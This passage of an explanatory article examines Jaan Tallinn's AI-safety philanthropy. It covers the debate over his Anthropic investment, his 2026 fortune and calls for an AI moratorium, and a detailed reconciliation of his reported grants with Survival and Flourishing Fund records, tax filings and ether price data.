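The first point matters most, because if his money did speed up AI, the good done with the profits has to make up for it. Another LessWrong writer argued that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI should have acted together to stop another such company from starting. Tallinn was sure that Anthropic could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but that its founders didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He conceded that investors known for caring about safety may have helped with recruitment. The writer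 came to think that a few hundred million dollars was probably available anyway.

Tallinn said the signal his investment sent had given him pause, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky at the time. A world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him. In 2023 he had told Semafor that he was of two minds about Anthropic. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but said "this is proliferation" because it added another competitor to the race. He had also argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, instead of taking one himself.

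Tallinn acknowledged a weakness in the third point. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if AI advances very quickly, the profits may arrive too late to spend. He called this "a big constraint" on his philanthropy. When asked directly whether he had taken any money out of Anthropic, he didn't say.

### Wealth and warnings in 2026

The constraint began to ease on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion the next day, up from $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The value of early investors' shares rose less than eighteenfold because Anthropic had issued new shares in the meantime.

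Two months before the listing, the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev estimated Tallinn's fortune at €10.3 billion, the largest in the country, counting his Anthropic stake for the first time. Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), a Russian-language article on a *Wall Street Journal* profile of him, reports the estimate. The $51 million he gave in 2024 was less than 0.5% of that fortune at the exchange rate of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because he could not easily have sold much of it in 2024, but it shows how much of his giving may still lie ahead.

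In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that he called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI models. He returned to his original worry, that AI was helping to build more AI. "That process needs to stop," he said (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He would let existing models stay in use, and he welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

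Tallinn would probably lose a great deal of money if governments did what he asked, because investors who value Anthropic at $1.1 trillion are presumably counting on its future models as well as its current ones. A moratorium on these terms would still let Anthropic go on selling its current models while nobody trained better ones. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

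## How far the figures can be checked

An outsider can check some of Tallinn's claims in a few minutes and others only in part. Public prices confirm the yearly minimums, and SFF's records name him as the donor of about five sixths of the money he reported giving. Timing is the weakest point, because a grant that SFF recommends in one year may not reach the recipient until the next. This delay could affect whether he met his minimum for 2024.

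### The price of ether

Tallinn gave ether's lowest price in 2022 as $993.64, which makes the minimum 20,000 × $993.64, or $19,872,800. He appears to have used a closing price, since ether briefly fell below $900 on 18 June 2022 before ending the day at about $994. A low of $890 would have made the minimum $17.8 million, about $2 million less.

Price sources give different figures for ether's low in a given year, partly because ether trades on many exchanges, and during a crash their prices can differ by tens of dollars. Some data sites average across exchanges, which smooths out a dip on any one of them. Others report closing prices, but the market never closes, so each site has to choose when its day ends.

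Tallinn doesn't seem to have used the same rule to choose the price every year. His price for 2021, $718.11, is lower than any daily close that year (the lowest was about $730, on 1 January), so it was probably a momentary low. The round $2,100.00 for 2024 also looks like a momentary low. Using closing prices would have raised the minimum by about $0.2 million for 2021 and perhaps $2 million for 2024.

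None of this changes the result. Given what he reported giving, he would have fallen short only if ether had never traded below $1,145 in 2022 or $2,550 in 2024, and in each year it traded well below that price.

### Following one gift

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, received $909,000 from Tallinn in 2023. The gift appears in three places, all of which give its purpose as general support. A commenter, Diziet, copied it from jaan.info into a comment on Tallinn's yearly LessWrong post. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed its own part and Lightspeed's separately in its announcement for late 2023, and the two add up to $909,154. SFF rounds this to $909,000 in its running list of all its grants.

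The three records agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't independent. Tallinn publishes one and is the main donor to SFF, which publishes the other two. SFF's announcement also shows only what it expected him to pay. The entry on jaan.info is better evidence that he paid it, and only the Center could confirm that it received the money.

Some of the other nine donations on Diziet's list match less closely. The right-hand column below comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list for 2023.

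| Recipient | On jaan.info | On SFF's list |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | none |
| Alignment Research Center (testing team) | $1,846,000 | $3,247,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | $1,733,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | $1,327,000 |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | $1,241,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 | $1,159,000 |
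| Carnegie Mellon University | $1,000,000 | none |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1,000,000 | $223,000 |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | none |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $909,000 |

Five of the ten grants match SFF's list. Three others, worth $4.8 million together, are missing from it, so Tallinn presumably made them directly. For MIT, the running list still shows the round's recommendation instead of the $1 million he had already given.

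The $1.4 million gap for the Alignment Research Center is harder to explain. Tallinn may have paid the rest in another year, or to METR, the Center's former testing team, which became a separate organisation at the end of 2023.

SFF's list for the first half of 2023 includes grants of $2,028,000 and $1,063,000 for FAR AI and $1,098,000 for Redwood Research that are missing from Diziet's top ten. Any of these would have made the top ten as a single donation. Tallinn may have paid them in instalments or outside 2023.

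The amounts in SFF's running list can also be too low. The list shows $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in late 2023, but a $600,000 speculation grant had replaced that amount.

### What tax filings show

US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It shows the total contributions a charity received and the larger grants it made to other American organisations. Charities report their biggest donors on a separate schedule, but most public charities may remove the names from the public copy. The Center for AI Safety's return can therefore show whether its income was large enough to include $909,000, but not whether the money came from Tallinn.

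Returns are more useful when an intermediary passes the money on. According to its homepage, the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation has to list its grants in its return, so a reader can look for a particular recipient and amount. But the return doesn't link each grant to a donor's account, and a foundation with many donors may give to the same charity for several of them.

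Many of Tallinn's recipients don't file Form 990. In 2024, for example, SFF's list included $1.2 million for HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC, a company, and an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Foreign charities follow their own countries' filing rules. Tallinn's personal tax returns are private.

Some recipients name their funders on their own websites. These pages are better evidence of a gift than anything from SFF or Tallinn, because the recipient has confirmed it, but they often leave out the amount.

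### How much SFF's records cover

SFF names the donor of each grant, so a reader can add up Tallinn's share for each year of the pledge. The sums below come from SFF's running list, except those for late 2023, which come from the announcement because the list does not include all the Lightspeed grants.

| Year | Endpoint grants he reported | Tallinn's grants in SFF's records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
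| 2020 | $4.3M | $3.6M | 84% |
| 2021 | $22M | $18.4M | 84% |
| 2022 | $22.9M | $18.2M | 80% |
| 2023 | $43.2M | $39.8M | 92% |
| 2024 | $51M | $39.2M | 77% |
| All five | $143.4M | $119.2M | 83% |

These ratios are rough because SFF lists recommendations, while Tallinn counts grants. They still show that a site other than his own lists the recipient and amount for most of his reported giving.

Tallinn's own estimate of about half is much lower. He gave it in the LessWrong discussion of his investment in Anthropic, when a reader asked whether a shortage of cash explained why SFF's evaluators could not make all the grants they wanted. He agreed, and also mentioned the price of cryptocurrency.

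The reader's count of $41 million in SFF grants for 2024 is easy to reproduce:

- $19.9 million from the main round
- $16.6 million from the Initiative Committee, which needs no applications
- $4.1 million from a small round for hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips

The Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson supplied $1.4 million of the hardware round, which leaves $39.2 million from Tallinn. His "half" makes more sense if he meant only the two rounds with applications. His share of those was $22.6 million, or 44% of the $51 million he reported for the year.

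The committee's grants include some of his largest. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, received $4 million, and Lightcone received $1.72 million. The Signal Foundation, which supports the messaging app Signal, received $1 million. SFF lists two identical $100,000 entries for Jacob Lagerros's work on chip hardware, which could be two grants or one listed twice.

An unsigned spreadsheet that sorts SFF's 2024 grants by cause leaves out the committee. It assigns $15.0 million to AI, $0.6 million to biosecurity and $2.7 million to other causes, for a total of $18.3 million, or 36% of what Tallinn reported for the year. Its compiler labels the topics as guesses and gives none for MIRI, which plainly works on AI. AI's 82% share of that total therefore describes the round reasonably well but is a poor guide to his giving as a whole.

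The spreadsheet's total for the round, $21.1 million, is also higher than the $19.86 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Ten recipients in the spreadsheet, including Atlas Computing with $795,000, do not appear in the announcement, while Lightcone's $513,500 appears only in the announcement. The compiler may have worked from an earlier version of the list.

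Two rows in the spreadsheet, worth $1.65 million, list SFF's sister company rather than Tallinn as the source. SFF's announcement credits both to him, so there is no reason to subtract them from his total.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put AI's share of that year's funding at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%.

### Why the totals don't match

SFF's 2025 round shows how far a recommendation can be from a payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the $34.33 million it recommended as follows:

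| Status at the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payment pending | $18.42M |
| Matching pledges | $8.83M |
| Already paid as speculation grants | $6.15M |
| Speculation grants that depended on matching | $0.88M |
| Speculation grants awarded but not yet paid | $0.05M |

Recipients had received less than a fifth of the money.

Some of the pending grants may never be made, because SFF warned that Tallinn might not complete a grant that proved too difficult or time-consuming to arrange.

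The $8.83 million in matching pledges was less certain still. To collect all of it, the recipients would have had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. Lightcone had chosen a ratio of 0.25, so it needed $2 million from others to collect $500,000 from Tallinn. The deadlines ran from the end of December 2025 to the end of September 2026, with those for about $7.0 million of the pledges falling in 2026. Adding the full $34.33 million to his giving for 2025 would almost certainly overstate the total.

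SFF's running list also marks MIRI's whole $1,607,000 as a matching pledge, including the $215,000 speculation grant that appeared to be unconditional. So MIRI may have needed outside donations to receive even that grant.

The same timing problem affects earlier years. Tallinn's grants in SFF's records for 2023 and the three large donations missing from its list total $44.6 million, but he reported $43.2 million. At least $1.4 million must therefore have been paid out in another year, fallen outside his count or never been paid out.

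The figures for re-granters are also hard to reconcile. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* puts the money he gave to four of them at $1.9 million, but SFF's list for that year shows $2.8 million for just two of the four, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. The figures probably differ because he paid part of the late 2021 round in 2022.

When a grant is counted matters most for 2024. When SFF announced that year's main round, $15.02 million of it was still unpaid. Tallinn later mentioned "2024 grants that were slow to disburse" and left them out of his figure for early 2025, which suggests that he counts a grant in the year he awards it. He exceeded the 2024 minimum by only $9 million, so he could have missed it if he had counted money only when it arrived and most of the $15 million arrived in 2025. But grants from late 2023 that he paid in early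 2024 would then count towards 2024, and they might have made up the difference. The dated list on jaan.info is the best place to check, if its dates are payment dates.

SFF's entries can also include other donors' money. In its 2026 round, the entry for Lightcone includes $178,000 from Tallinn, a matching pledge of $493,000 and $3,011,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Crediting the whole entry to Tallinn would overstate his part more than fivefold.

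Tallinn left an unnamed project out of his 2021 total. If he added it to a later year, that year's total would include spending from earlier.

Tallinn's five-year total of $143 million is not comparable with SFF's similar cumulative figure. Granted AI's *Survival and Flourishing Fund AI Safety Grant*, an undated listing for applicants, puts the gifts and grants that SFF has organised at about $152 million. SFF's grants began in 2019, before the pledge, and continued after it ended. They include money from other donors, such as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and leave out many of Tallinn's direct gifts. SFF's total is also still growing. The fund expected to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round alone, more than Tallinn reported for any year of the pledge.

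### How much to trust the list

No outside audit of Tallinn's totals appears to exist. There is no sign that he has revised a past total on jaan.info. His LessWrong posts record each year's figure as he first announced it, so an unannounced revision would be easy to spot.

The best reason to trust Tallinn's figures is that he names the recipients. If he invented a $1 million grant, the supposed recipient's staff and board would know it was false, and its other donors might too. Everyone who knew would have to keep quiet, and for a large exaggeration that would mean people at many organisations. He has also volunteered details that make his figures look less impressive, such as the re-granters in 2021 and the running costs in later years.

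Recipients are a weaker check on small errors. Many hope for another grant and have little reason to publicly dispute a date or a rounded amount. Each can check only its own entry, so it would not notice if Tallinn counted another recipient's grant twice or put it in the wrong year.

Errors of that kind could plausibly change a year's total by a few million dollars. That would hardly matter for 2023, but his margin in 2022 was only about $3 million.
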